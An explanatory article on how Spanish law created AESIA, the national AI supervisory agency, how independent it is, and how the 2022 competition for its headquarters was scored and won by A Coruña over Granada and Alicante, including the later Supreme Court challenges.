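# The creation of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, and the choice of A Coruña as its seat

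## What AESIA is and how Spanish law created it

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial, or AESIA) is the state agency that Spain set up to oversee AI systems and enforce the national and European rules on them. In Spain, a state agency is a public body attached to a ministry, with its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy. AESIA has its headquarters in A Coruña, a port city in Galicia. Spain's parliament first provided for the agency in December 2021, in the budget law for 2022, before the European Union adopted its AI regulation, the AI Act, in 2024.

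In 2026 the government sent parliament a bill to divide up supervision under that regulation. The parliamentary gazette published it on 12 June, according to AEDAF (2026), the Spanish association of tax advisers. As Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) described the bill in May, existing authorities would continue to supervise products that already have sectoral rules, such as machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices. AESIA would be the main supervisor of other systems, including those for employment, biometrics and education, with roles for the data protection agency and the General Council of the Judiciary.

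### Why Spain wanted a supervisor before the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would have obliged each member state to select a "national supervisory authority". This authority was to supervise the application of the regulation, coordinate the tasks that fell to the member state, serve as the Commission's single point of contact and represent the country on a European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Spanish government set out these duties in the preamble to the BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), the decree that approved AESIA's statute, and gave them as a ground for creating the agency. (The BOE, or Boletín Oficial del Estado, is the gazette in which Spain publishes its laws and decrees.)

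The AI Act was still a non-binding proposal when the government approved the decree in August 2023. The proposal required each country to select an authority, but that could be a regulator it already had. It therefore explains why Spain expected to need a supervisor, but not why it built a new one so early. The government wrote in the decree's preamble that it was preparing in advance for the coming obligations, and it used an urgent procedure for that reason. AESIA's initial action plan has an annex on the alternatives that came up before the agency was created.

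The government also had domestic reasons. It had adopted a national AI strategy in 2020 and made it Reform 1 of Component 16 of the Recovery, Transformation and Resilience Plan, the programme of reforms and investments that Spain finances with EU recovery money. In the decree's preamble, the government presented the agency as fulfilling the plan. ESMARTCITY (2022), a Spanish news site on urban technology, likewise placed the agency within the strategy, the plan and the government's España Digital 2026 agenda.

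The 2020 strategy's plans for oversight also included a public observatory of the social impact of algorithms, according to *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency* (2023) by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making. The article reported that more than two years later nothing was known about the observatory.

### The budget law: a mandate to bring forward a law

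AESIA's legal origin is the 130th additional provision of the BOE's *Ley 22/2021, de 28 de diciembre, de Presupuestos Generales del Estado* (2021), the state budget for 2022. Additional provisions come after the main articles of a Spanish law, and legislators often use them for matters outside the law's main subject.

The provision is headed "Creation of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence", but its first paragraph only authorises the government to promote a law creating the agency, in accordance with article 91 of Law 40/2015, the general law on the Spanish public sector. This added very little to the government's powers, because article 87 of the constitution already gives it the right to introduce bills. The provision's practical value was that parliament endorsed the project and outlined the future body. It would be a state agency with administrative powers,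 and would take measures to reduce significant risks from AI to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It would also develop, supervise and monitor the projects of the national AI strategy.

Two other clauses of the same law confirm the narrow reading. The 122nd additional provision, on a culture voucher for 18-year-olds, uses the words "se crea" (is hereby created). In the 117th, parliament directly authorised the creation of the State Agency for Digital Administration under article 91, with the words "se autoriza la creación". Parliament used neither of these stronger wordings for AESIA. The government also read the AESIA provision narrowly. Its September 2022 agreement opening the procedure to choose a headquarters described the provision as authority to promote a law (BOE, 2022).

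The budget also set aside 5 million euros for the launch, according to ESMARTCITY, though the 130th provision itself contains no figures. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted 2022 Budget Law including funding for the Spanish Agency*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives the same amount but states that a government decree would create the agency, omitting the law that the provision called for.

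Funding is the most likely reason the budget law included provisions on the agency. The law's preamble summarises the Constitutional Court's case law on what a budget law may contain. Besides the revenue forecast and the authorisation of spending, it may include only matters that directly relate to revenue, spending or general economic policy and that help carry out the budget or the government's economic policy. A clause describing a new agency, next to an allocation for launching it, could plausibly meet that test.

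The clause is open to objection because most of it is about a regulator's tasks and independence, which have little to do with public accounts. The preamble contains only a general statement that every provision in the law respects the Court's doctrine, with no specific argument for AESIA. The objection mattered much less in practice a year later, when parliament gave the agency a separate basis in an ordinary law.

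### The start-ups law: permission to create the agency

That basis is the seventh additional provision of the BOE's *Ley 28/2022, de 21 de diciembre* (2022), on the promotion of the start-up ecosystem. Its heading again refers to the "creation" of the agency, but Parliament again only authorized the government to create AESIA, using the words "se autoriza la creación" and citing article 91 of Law 40/2015.

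The provision closely follows the Digital Administration clause, including a paragraph that entrusts the agency's legal defence to the State's lawyers. Compared with the 2021 text on AESIA, it adds powers of inspection and sanction, but only those that national and European rules assign to the agency. It also lists five aims: awareness and training, advice to society, cooperation with other supervisors, real-world testing of AI systems, and supervision of their launch, use and sale. It drops the job of developing the national strategy's projects.

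The rest of the law covers tax rates, stock options, visas and similar matters. The government had not planned to include AESIA in it. The bill as introduced, which the Congreso de los Diputados published, had eight additional provisions, none of them on the agency, so parliament must have added the clause during the bill's passage.

The government probably used the start-ups law for AESIA out of convenience, since it needed a law and already had this digital-economy bill before parliament. A separate bill would have had to go through parliament from the beginning. ESMARTCITY (2022) reported that the ministry had promoted the start-ups law through its Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, the department to which the law attached AESIA. Congress gave the law its final approval on 1 December 2022, and the law dates from 21 December, 16 days after the cabinet had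 chosen the agency's seat.

### The royal decree: creation

Spain's cabinet, the Council of Ministers, approved Royal Decree 729/2023 on 22 August 2023. The decree's single article creates AESIA under the authorisation in the start-ups law and approves its statute, which sets out the agency's functions, organs and internal rules. The BOE published the decree on 2 September, and it entered into force the next day. AESIA did not start operating then, because the decree made its start depend on the first meeting of its governing council, for which it allowed up to three months.

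So neither law created AESIA. The first authorised the government to promote a law, the second authorised the agency's creation, and the decree carried it out. Later official texts have blurred this. The BOE's *Orden TDF/774/2025, de 11 de julio, de delegación de competencias* (2025), a ministerial order, states that the seventh additional provision "crea" the agency. Article 3 of the agency's statute, which AESIA quoted in the BOE's *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (2025), refers in the same phrase to the agency's "Ley de creación" and to the "autorización" in Law 28/2022. The headings of the two provisions are a likely source of the confusion, but the operative words are clear and should prevail over a heading or a later description.

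This division between law and decree has a precedent in the 2006 law on state agencies (BOE, 2006), under which parliament first authorised an agency and defined its purpose, and the cabinet then created it by royal decree. Parliament has since repealed that law, but the 2022 wording follows the same pattern. Article 91 requires a basis in law, which raises the question of whether permission to create a body is enough. In the preamble to the 2023 decree, the government said the start-ups law had met the requirement. It also approved the decree "de acuerdo con el Consejo de Estado", the formula for a text that follows the opinion of the Council of State, the government's highest advisory body.

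Public criticism of the project had other targets. The people whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed in early 2023 did not dispute the legislative route. They objected to how the government was designing the agency:

- **Money.** The budget was the main point of dispute between the Secretariat of State and other ministries. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser there, replied that the department wanted more than the initial 5 million euros, but that this depended on the finance ministry. One option was to let the agency keep the fines it imposed.
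- **Staff.** The government expected about 40 employees, all of them state officials with technical, administrative or legal profiles. The digital rights activist Judith Membrives asked how such a staff could observe the social impact of AI. Ruiz de Toledo did not rule out bringing in outside professionals.
- **Participation.** More than fifty social organisations had asked in September 2022 to take part in the design. Carme Artigas, then secretary of state, received several of their representatives some weeks later, but four months after the meeting the government had not contacted them again.
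- **Outsourcing.** David Cabo of the Civio Foundation warned that if private contractors designed the agency's processes, the knowledge would stay outside it.

### What the agency does and who runs it

Enforcement is only one of the twelve powers that Article 10 of the statute gives AESIA. The first ten are largely about promotion and support: test environments for innovative systems, energy-efficient AI, work against discriminatory bias, a voluntary certification scheme, the study of trends and social impact, training, market stimulation, and several forms of cooperation with companies and public programmes. The eleventh is supervision, together with the power to impose penalties as European rules provide. The twelfth covers any further function that new legislation may assign.

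Article 4 lists supervision first among the agency's tasks, though the order has no legal force. In 2023 the AI Act was not yet in force, and the government wrote in the preamble that supervision would be voluntary until European rules arrived, through quality seals for responsible AI. Under article 4, the health ministry and the medicines agency keep their powers over medicines and medical devices, and the labour ministry and its inspectorate keep theirs over employment relations.

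The statute makes the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence the president of AESIA. The president is the agency's highest legal representative, chairs its Governing Council, breaks ties there, and can issue the resolutions and guidelines that the agency's work requires. A director manages the agency day to day, and the council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal.

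The council has nine members: the president, the director, four representatives of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, one representative each from the finance and industry ministries, and one AI expert whom two advisory bodies propose jointly. The minister for economic affairs appoints the ordinary members. The secretary of state and the four economic affairs representatives hold five of the nine votes, enough to appoint or remove a director without other votes.

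### How independent is AESIA?

This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the 130th provision of the budget law, whose second paragraph says the agency will act with "plena independencia orgánica y funcional" (full organic and functional independence) from public administrations. But the fourth paragraph of the same provision attaches the agency to the Secretariat of State. Parliament kept that attachment in the start-ups law but omitted the reference to independence.

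The statute restores part of the idea in weaker terms. Article 8 lists "autonomy" among the agency's principles, but defines it as the capacity to manage the resources it is given. It also lists "technical independence", which rests on the staff's training, specialisation and professional responsibility, and adds that the agency will exercise its powers with full autonomy. This has some substance because decisions of the council, the president or the director exhaust the administrative route, so a company contesting a penalty would normally go to court and could not appeal to the minister.

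These rules give some protection to the agency's functional independence, its freedom to decide cases without instructions. But the agency lacks organic independence, because its leadership comes from the government. A serving senior government official presides over it and proposes its director, and the ministry approves its annual objectives.

AESIA's link to the ministry may do little harm when it supervises private companies, though the department that promotes the use of AI also chairs the body that supervises it. The link is more of a concern with public systems, because an agency under a secretary of state would be bringing cases against other state bodies. Spanish authorities have used algorithms such as Veripol and Viogen for years, and the plan that AlgorithmWatch described in 2023 was for an entity independent from the government that would oversee algorithms in both the private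 and the public sector. Spanish law has a form meant to provide greater distance from the government, the independent administrative authority, which is the status of the data protection agency, but parliament made AESIA a state agency.

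## How the competition for the headquarters was run

AESIA was the first body to go through a new procedure for deciding where Spanish state bodies have their headquarters. *Real Decreto 209/2022, de 22 de marzo* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2022) sets out the rules. The Council of Ministers approved it less than six months before opening the competition for AESIA.

### The rules in Royal Decree 209/2022

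The decree is meant to place more state bodies outside Madrid. In the preamble, the government argued that the legal principle of territorial deconcentration rules out a state administration located entirely in the capital. It added that the constitution makes Madrid the capital but does not specify where public bodies must be based. The government expected a headquarters to bring jobs to the surrounding area and make it easier for people to work for the state wherever they live. Isabel Rodríguez, then minister of territorial policy, called this "compartir Estado" (sharing the state) in the Ministerio de Política Territorial's press release *Isabel Rodríguez* (2022).

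The decree does not bar towns in the Madrid region, and one of them, Leganés, bid for AESIA. The selection criteria were meant to favor other places. In the preamble, the government mentioned priority for areas with high unemployment, attention to population decline, and a larger state presence in regions where it has been small. It also wrote that the cabinet would for the first time have to give reasons for choosing a particular town.

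Regional parliaments, regional governments and the full councils of local authorities may bid. A bid can propose one or more municipalities and can offer the state a building, money towards setting up the headquarters, or help for staff who have to move. A bidder must give a date for each promise and commit to covering the state's set-up or relocation costs if it breaks one. If a bidder breaks a promise, the commission that advises on the choice can also propose reopening the competition.

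The government wanted these offers partly to save money. When it announced the policy in February 2022, it presented them as a way for the state to share the cost of new headquarters, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno aprueba un acuerdo que regulará el proceso de desconcentración* (2022). But the offers favour authorities that own a spare building or have money to spend, which works against the aim of helping poorer areas.

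The Council of Ministers opens the procedure and makes the final decision after receiving an opinion from the Consultative Commission. The commission may also consider places that nobody has proposed, but in AESIA's case it looked only at the bids.

The government still uses the decree. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), eight cities were competing to host the State Public Health Agency in 2026. They included Barcelona, Granada and Zaragoza, which had all bid for AESIA.

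### Who sat on the Consultative Commission

The commission has twelve permanent voting members. Three are from the ministry of territorial policy: the minister, who chairs the commission, and two senior officials. The other nine come from eight other ministries, including two from the finance ministry. The ministry responsible for the body whose seat is being decided can send one more representative, with the same rights. The commission decides by simple majority.

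Official documents differ on how senior the members were. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), which announced the choice of A Coruña, includes the ministry's assessment of the bids, and a footnote there lists eight other ministers as members. The footnote is almost certainly wrong. Under the decree, each ministry was to appoint someone with the rank of director general or above, and the members whom the Ministerio de Política Territorial named in April 2022 were all officials apart from Rodríguez. The economic affairs ministry, for example, had appointed the deputy director of its minister's private office.

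That ministry had an unusually large part in the competition. Its minister and Rodríguez jointly proposed both the opening of the procedure and the final choice. It had a permanent seat on the commission and, as AESIA's future parent ministry, the right to a second. It also scored the bids. The decree requires a report from the parent ministry, so this was within the rules, and the ministry knew best what the agency would need. The decree also allows the commission's secretariat to consult other institutions, but the only report on the merits of the bids that the December order mentions is the ministry's.

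### Why the government chose the seat first

The government did not have to hold a competition. A transitional provision of the decree makes the procedure optional for bodies that an earlier law had authorised or provided for, and the 2022 budget law had already provided for AESIA.

The cabinet also chose to hold the competition before the agency existed. Normally it starts the procedure once a body exists, but article 6.1 lets it start sooner if it gives reasons and supplies a memorandum on the future body's functions and approximate staff. The cabinet gave two reasons in its agreement of 13 September, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden PCM/946/2022, de 3 de octubre* (2022). It wanted the agency to create a centre of innovation that would draw AI specialists to the chosen area. It also thought an early choice would help the agency contribute to the goals of the recovery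 plan.

Neither reason explains the timing very well. An agency can attract specialists to a city whether the government picks the city before or after creating the agency. A few weeks later, the order that published the criteria, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Orden TER/948/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022), included the more practical argument that the winning town would need time to prepare. The commission gave this as a reason for handling the procedure urgently, but it is also the best argument for choosing the seat before creating the agency.

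### From the opening to the deadline

The Council of Ministers opened the procedure on 13 September 2022 and declared it urgent on 27 September. The commission set the criteria two days later, and the BOE published them with the 13 September agreement on 5 October. Bidders then had one month, and the period closed on Monday 7 November.

Besides the winner's need for time, the commission gave three grounds for urgency:

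- The budget law, as the commission read it, called for the agency's creation during 2022.
- The proposed AI Act would soon bring duties for a national authority.
- A quick start would help with the commitments that Spain had made to the European Commission under the recovery plan.

The economic affairs ministry explained it differently in its assessment of the bids. It cited the attention AESIA had received as the first body to go through the procedure, and the fact that the concurrent competition for the Spanish Space Agency would also be urgent.

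The case for urgency was weak. Bidders learned from the October order that the agency would not be fully running before June 2023. Under the normal six-month limit, the cabinet could have decided as late as 13 March 2023 and still left the winner more than two months to prepare. The government also missed the 2022 target for creating the agency, approving the founding decree only in August 2023.

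Declaring the procedure urgent halves its deadlines, so the ministry had ten days for its report instead of twenty, and the cabinet had three months for the whole procedure. Bidders still had a full month. The decree exempts the bidding period from the cut only if the cabinet declares urgency while that period is running, and here the cabinet declared it eight days before the criteria were published. Read literally, the rule would have given bidders about two weeks. They all got the same extra time, so it is hard to see whom it could have harmed.

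### What bidders had to plan for

The October order required at least 400 square metres for the initial staff of about 40. Bidders also had to allow for the equipment and rooms the agency would need for its pilot projects, and for more staff once the EU regulation was in place.

The commission grouped its criteria under four headings: general elements, suitability for the agency's needs, characteristics of the locality, and bidders' offers. It also wanted each bid to come with a statement of support from the regional government. If a region had more than one bid, its government was to rank them.

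### The 16 bids

The competition drew 16 bids from 11 of Spain's 17 regions. Five regions had two each:

- **Andalusia:** Granada and Jerez de la Frontera
- **Castile and León:** Salamanca and Segovia
- **Catalonia:** Barcelona and Sant Cugat del Vallès
- **Galicia:** A Coruña and Ourense
- **Valencian Community:** Alicante and Onda

The other six bids came from Gijón (Asturias), Guadalajara (Castile-La Mancha), Leganés (Madrid), Palma (Balearic Islands), Zaragoza (Aragon) and the island of Tenerife (Canary Islands).

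Some candidates had been preparing for months. Andalusia's government declared its support for Granada on 7 June, three months before the competition opened, in the Boletín Oficial de la Junta de Andalucía's *Acuerdo de 7 de junio de 2022, del Consejo de Gobierno* (2022). Jerez de la Frontera, in the same region, still submitted a bid. The bid lists in the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *“Éxito y gran acogida” del procedimiento para determinar las sedes* (2022) show that Jerez, Ourense and Tenerife also bid for the Space Agency.

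Fourteen of the AESIA bids arrived on time. The bids from Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès arrived after midnight, on 8 November. Early that morning, officials from both councils contacted the Ministry of Territorial Policy and blamed technical problems outside their control. The commission's secretariat then asked the government department that ran the ministry's online portal for a report, and the department could not rule out a fault.

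On 14 November the commission voted unanimously to admit both bids, because the councils had supplied documents indicating that they had tried to submit on time and nobody could establish with certainty that the portal had worked. This seems reasonable, since bidders had to use the portal. The decision did not affect the result, as neither town was among the three that the ministry rated highest.

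### The scoring grid

The economic affairs ministry turned the commission's criteria into a grid with a maximum of 87 points. It worked along similar lines to the science ministry, which was scoring the bids for the Space Agency. The December order in the Boletín Oficial del Estado contains the full grid:

| Group | Criteria | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General elements | 4 | 12 | 14% |
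| Suitability for the agency's needs | 2 | 9 | 10% |
| Characteristics of the locality | 11 | 48 | 55% |
| Bidders' offers | 4 | 18 | 21% |
| **Total** | **21** | **87** | **100%** |

The ministry split some of the 21 criteria into parts, which gave 29 items to score. For each item, a bid scored 0 if it did not mention the matter, 1 if it mentioned the matter without supporting data, 2 if it met the criterion and 3 if it met the criterion excellently. The ministry's AI unit and the private office of the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI agreed on this scale.

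The ministry then divided the 87 points into five equal bands of 17.4 points: not valid, valid, good, very good and excellent. The top band started at 69.6, so a bid scored in whole marks needed 70 points to reach it.

The ministry scored only bids that offered a building of at least 400 square metres, on the ground that the October order had set this condition. The order calls a suitable building a priority and requires that any building have room for all the staff, but it does not state that a bid without one would be excluded. The difference affected no bid, because the commission found that all 16 met the requirements, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022).

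A more serious weakness is that the October order lists the criteria without assigning points to them. The BOE published the scoring grid only on 6 December, the day after the decision. Bidders knew a building would count for a lot, because the commission had written that it would especially value one, but they could not tell from the order that transport links would be worth three times as much as unemployment.

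### What the weights favoured

The characteristics of the locality were worth 48 points, or 55% of the total. Transport accounted for 9 of these, and the other 39 were for universities, research groups, companies and public initiatives, nearly all of them connected with AI or digital technology. Several items overlapped, so a strong university department could earn points for its AI research groups, for groups in fields such as machine learning and cybersecurity, for work on language processing and for its publications.

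Unemployment and depopulation were worth 3 points each, together about 7% of the total. Social and territorial cohesion was worth another 3. A town could score zero on all three and still reach 78 points, well inside the top band. The building and its equipment were worth 15 points, more than these three criteria combined, because they were scored under both suitability and bidders' offers.

These weights are defensible for a specialised agency, and the decree lists a good fit with the body's sector among its principles. But they favoured cities that already had a university and a technology industry over the declining areas the government had emphasised when presenting the policy.

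The scale further weakened the social criteria because it had no formula for converting a town's unemployment rate into a score. Marks depended instead on how well a bid documented the problem and on what the ministry judged excellent.

The ministry gave every bid full marks for improving public services and for road access, because it concluded that neither item could distinguish between the candidates. The other 27 items were worth 81 points in total. A bid that met the criterion on each of them, but did no better, would have finished with 60 points, in the "very good" band. To reach the top band, it also had to be excellent on ten of them. Only A Coruña, Alicante and Granada did so.

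## Why A Coruña was chosen and how Granada contested it

The Consultative Commission met on 5 December 2022, thirteen days after receiving the ministry's report on the 16 bids. It voted unanimously to recommend A Coruña, and the Council of Ministers chose the city the same day. At that meeting, the Council also chose Seville as the seat of the Spanish Space Agency, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial.

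In its agreement, the cabinet said only that A Coruña best met the requirements, and it referred to the commission's opinion for the grounds. The BOE published that opinion the next day, along with the ministry's report. These two documents contain nearly all of the official case for A Coruña.

### The three leading bids

The December order in the Boletín Oficial del Estado includes the ministry's individual assessments of the three bids in its "excellence" band (A Coruña, Alicante and Granada), but not of the other thirteen.

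| | A Coruña | Alicante | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,961 m² | 1,090 m² | 1,074 m² |
| Unemployment rate cited | 10.9% (city) | 19.37% | 25.7% (city) |
| University publications cited | Galicia-wide figures for all fields | 378 on AI in ten years | 3,498 on AI, 1990–2022 |
| Set-up and running costs | No commitment | Regional government pays for 25 years | Up to €1.3 million |
| Help for staff | Payments for health care, housing and education | Support and advice | Relocation service, up to €100,000 |
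| Projection of the agency's impact | Figures without a detailed analysis | Included | Included |

A Coruña's clearest advantage was its building, which had nearly five times the required space and almost twice as much as either rival's. But the other two buildings were also large enough for the initial staff of about 40, and Alicante's had office space for 85 to 90 people, with room to expand. A Coruña's extra space would matter mainly if the agency grew a lot.

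Granada had the strongest evidence on research. The University of Granada's AI publications had been cited 87,041 times, an average of about 25 citations each, compared with about 8 for the University of Alicante's. Granada's university also had more than 185 researchers in the field and was the only Spanish university in US News's October 2022 world ranking for AI. The University of A Coruña could cite 74 AI projects since 2012, ten research groups and a new AI degree shared with Galicia's other two public universities. For publications, however, the ministry relied on figures for Galician science as a whole, such as the region's share of Spanish patents.

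All three cities still got an "excellent" for publications. The scale stopped at 3 points, so Granada could not gain anything from being far ahead.

The comparison of companies is less clear because the bidders counted different things. A Coruña reported 103 technology companies that worked with AI, and Alicante reported 148 in the city alone. Granada reported 874 technology companies across its whole province but gave no separate total for AI.

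The bids also offered the state different kinds of support. In Alicante, the Valencian government would pay the agency's rent, maintenance, cleaning and energy for 25 years. Granada's €1.3 million was for adapting the building, equipment, welcome services and training, but the ministry would have to pay for moving officials. Granada also promised to hand over its building, a former hospital, in time for the agency to start work there from June 2023.

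A Coruña's bid focused on benefits for the agency's staff. The city offered families up to €2,200 for dental care, up to €4,800 in case of illness, a subsidy of up to 60% of the interest on a home loan, and study grants. The ministry and the commission both noted that the bid made no commitment on the costs of setting up the headquarters.

They also noted that A Coruña had not supplied a detailed projection of the agency's impact. This is hard to hold against the city, because the projections from Granada and Alicante were extraordinary for an agency with 40 employees. Granada predicted about 10,000 new jobs within five years and a 4% rise in the province's GDP, and Alicante's bid included a figure of 33,250 additional jobs by 2035. A Coruña's estimate was more modest, at just over 1,300 jobs.

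### How the commission justified its choice

The commission wrote that A Coruña was the city that best met the requirements. Its opinion assesses A Coruña's bid against each criterion but contains no comparable analysis of Alicante or Granada, although Royal Decree 209/2022 calls for an opinion that analyses the possible seats, in the plural. The commission could answer that it attached the ministry's report, which covers all three cities. But that report does not compare them with one another, so neither document explains why A Coruña was better than the other two.

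The only direct comparison with other bids is on unemployment. The ministry had rated A Coruña "optimal" on this criterion, although the local rate was below the national average of 12.67% and the bid contained no evidence that the agency would reduce unemployment. The ministry even observed that A Coruña was better placed than cities with more unemployment, which is a reason for a low score if the aim is to help areas that need jobs. The commission corrected this, writing that A Coruña scored lower than other bids.

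The commission also raised the rating of A Coruña's commitments to the state from the ministry's "very positive" to "excellent", while repeating that the commitment on costs was missing. The ministry had given Alicante only a "very positive" for an offer that included 25 years of running costs.

On social and territorial cohesion, the commission added arguments that are not in the ministry's assessment:

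- **Income.** Average net income per person was €11,453 in Galicia, against €12,269 in Spain. The ministry's report gives a lower figure for the province of Granada, €10,463.
- **State presence.** The commission wrote that Galicia had fewer state bodies than its population and social weight would justify. It gave no figures, but this was a reason that the government had built into the new procedure from the start.

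Much of the evidence for A Coruña concerned Galicia as a whole. The commission rated the city "excellent" on depopulation because of ageing and decline in the Galician countryside, and counted the airports of Santiago de Compostela, Vigo and Porto among its transport links. The ministry treated the other cities similarly, crediting Granada with Málaga's airport. Using regional evidence made it easier for a relatively prosperous city to score well on criteria meant for struggling areas.

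The government's announcement also focused largely on Galicia. The Ministerio de Política Territorial cited cooperation with northern Portugal, work on Spain's co-official languages and the links between Galician research and business. It described the assessment as objective and technical, but said the choice also reflected the government's commitment to spreading public bodies across the country.

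That second consideration may have counted for more than the documents show. Seville and Granada are both in Andalusia, so choosing Granada would have put both new agencies in the same region on the same day. Neither the commission nor the cabinet gave this as a reason, but it would have been a natural concern for a government that wanted to distribute state bodies more evenly.

### The missing scores and an unofficial reconstruction

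The government published the scoring grid, but the ministry's report and the commission's opinion, as they appear in the BOE, don't give any city's total score or its marks on individual criteria. The only figure given for the three finalists is the 69.6-point minimum for the top band, which all three reached.

The ministry listed the best-rated bids as Granada, Alicante and A Coruña. This order could be a ranking, but the ministry did not call it one, and it is also the reverse of the alphabetical order the ministry used a few lines later.

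Readers also cannot work out the marks from the wording of the assessments. The ministry used "excellent" only for the top mark on its scale, but in its assessments it also wrote "optimal", "magnificent", "maximum" and "very positive", without explaining how these terms corresponded to points. For some items, it described what a city had without rating it.

An unsigned spreadsheet on the website of El Independiente de Granada, a local news outlet, is an unofficial attempt to convert the published adjectives into points. It gives A Coruña 83.6 points, Alicante 83.5 and Granada 79.

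The compiler gave full marks for "very positive" as well as for "excellent", and usually 2 points where the ministry had only listed a city's assets. Some of the marks are fractions, such as 2.8 for A Coruña on unemployment, which the ministry's scale did not include. Small changes to these assumptions alter the order:

| Way of scoring | A Coruña | Alicante | Granada |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreadsheet as published | 83.6 | 83.5 | 79 |
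| A Coruña gets 0 for the missing commitment on costs | 80.8 | 83.5 | 79 |
| As above, and 1 for unemployment | 79 | 83.5 | 79 |
| "Very positive" earns 2 points per item for every city | 78.8 | 76 | 78 |
| Granada gets full marks on five items that the ministry described without rating | 83.6 | 83.5 | 85 |

The ministry's own rules support the second row most strongly. Commitments were worth up to 9 points, 3 for each of three promises, so a bid that left one out could earn at most 6. The compiler gave A Coruña 8.8. The third row is based on the rule that a claim without supporting data earned 1 point.

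In the spreadsheet, each of the three cities comes first in at least one version, and all the totals stay within the "excellence" band. The published assessments are therefore too vague to establish whether A Coruña won on points. The ministry could have avoided this by publishing its marks.

### Granada's objections

A broad coalition backed Granada's bid. The university and the other signatories of the Pacto por Granada, a local agreement, took part in the event when the city registered its bid on 4 November 2022 (Universidad de Granada, *Inscripción de la candidatura oficial de Granada a la Agencia Española*, 2022). Participants included Francisco Herrera, who was both a professor of AI at the university and the city's councillor for science. A Coruña was also united behind its bid, which all the groups on its council voted for on 21 October, according to the Ayuntamiento de A Coruña (2022).

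Granada's objections to the decision concerned politics as well as merit. The provincial council and the Andalusian government called the choice "partisan", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*.

A local association, Juntos por Granada, alleged that Nadia Calviño, the minister for economic affairs, who comes from A Coruña, had "induced" the choice, as reported in The Objective's *El TS admite el recurso de una asociación de Granada*.

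Calviño had an important formal role because her ministry scored the candidate cities and she was one of the two ministers who proposed A Coruña to the cabinet. The ministry's generous rating of A Coruña on unemployment invites suspicion, but the ministry also rated Granada "excellent" overall, and the commission, with members from nine ministries, voted unanimously. Nothing in the published documents shows that Calviño intervened on behalf of A Coruña. Law 40/2015 does not require officials to withdraw from a case merely because they come from one of the competing cities.

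On the day of the decision, before the association went to court, the Ministerio de Política Territorial defended the choice by pointing to the commission's unanimity and the "objective and technical" assessment of the bids. This only partly answers the charge of favouritism, because the government did not publish the marks outsiders would have needed to check the assessment.

### The Supreme Court cases

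The city and the university each took the decision to the Supreme Court, which directly hears challenges to acts of the Council of Ministers. The BOE's *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023* (2023) lists the city's case as number 2/78/2023 and the university's as 2/85/2023. In that notice, the government agreed to send the court its file on the competition and gave anyone with an interest in defending the choice of A Coruña nine days to join the proceedings.

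Like Granada, the political group Teruel Existe went to court over the new procedure. It challenged the choice of Seville for the Space Agency in case 2/79/2023 (BOE, 2023).

The court initially admitted Juntos por Granada's case without settling whether the association had the right to sue. Under Spanish administrative law, a claimant normally needs a right or legitimate interest that the decision affects. According to Ahora Granada, the judges later held that the association lacked standing and did not examine its request. The case therefore appears to have produced no ruling on the allegation about Calviño.

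Granada had standing but failed to get the decision suspended while the case was pending. A Spanish court can order a suspension only if carrying out the decision might defeat the purpose of the lawsuit. The judges saw no risk of an irreversible situation. This is understandable, since the agency did not yet exist when Granada sued, and the state could still have moved the headquarters if Granada had won. A Coruña and the government did not sign the agreement handing over a building, La Terraza, until June 2024 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024).

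Granada also lost the main case. The judgment probably dates from around December 2023, because Ahora Granada's report on the reactions to it places the cabinet's decision a year earlier. The mayor of Granada called the judgment "unjust".

The central point, according to Ahora Granada's summary, was that the Council of Ministers makes the final, reasoned choice. This fits the division of roles in Royal Decree 209/2022. The cabinet did not have to follow a ranking, so a higher score for Granada would probably not have been enough to win the case.

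The Spanish constitution limits the cabinet's freedom by prohibiting arbitrary action by public authorities and letting the courts review whether the administration acts legally. Judges can check whether the government followed the procedure, relied on correct facts and gave adequate reasons. If the law leaves several options open, they do not normally replace the government's preference with their own. Judges could have considered Granada's best arguments: the commission had not compared the finalists, and it had called A Coruña's commitments excellent although one of the three was missing. But A Coruña met the requirements and had real strengths, so Granada would have struggled to show that the choice was arbitrary.

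The Supreme Court had upheld an earlier cabinet choice between competing towns. On 27 May 2014, it rejected challenges by Ascó and Yebra to the selection of Villar de Cañas as the site of a national nuclear waste storage facility.

### The seat decisions of 2026

The government still allocates headquarters by cabinet decision. On 9 June 2026 it decided the seat of the independent authority that investigates rail, maritime and civil aviation accidents (BOE, *Orden PJC/582/2026, de 9 de junio*, 2026).

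In July it chose Zaragoza for the State Public Health Agency. Granada lost again, along with Barcelona, León, Lugo, Murcia, Oviedo and Toledo. This time the loudest complaint came from Galicia, where Lugo's city council blamed the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and attributed the result to "a political process", according to *Lugo pierde ante Zaragoza y se queda sin sede de la Agencia* (Siso Zapata, 2026).

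## When AESIA began work and whether it was the EU's first AI supervisor

Spain's cabinet chose A Coruña as AESIA's seat in December 2022, and the agency had a statute from August 2023, but nobody worked for it in the city until February 2025. Whether AESIA was the EU's first AI supervisor depends on which of these steps counts as its start and on what a supervisor must be able to do.

### From the statute to a working office

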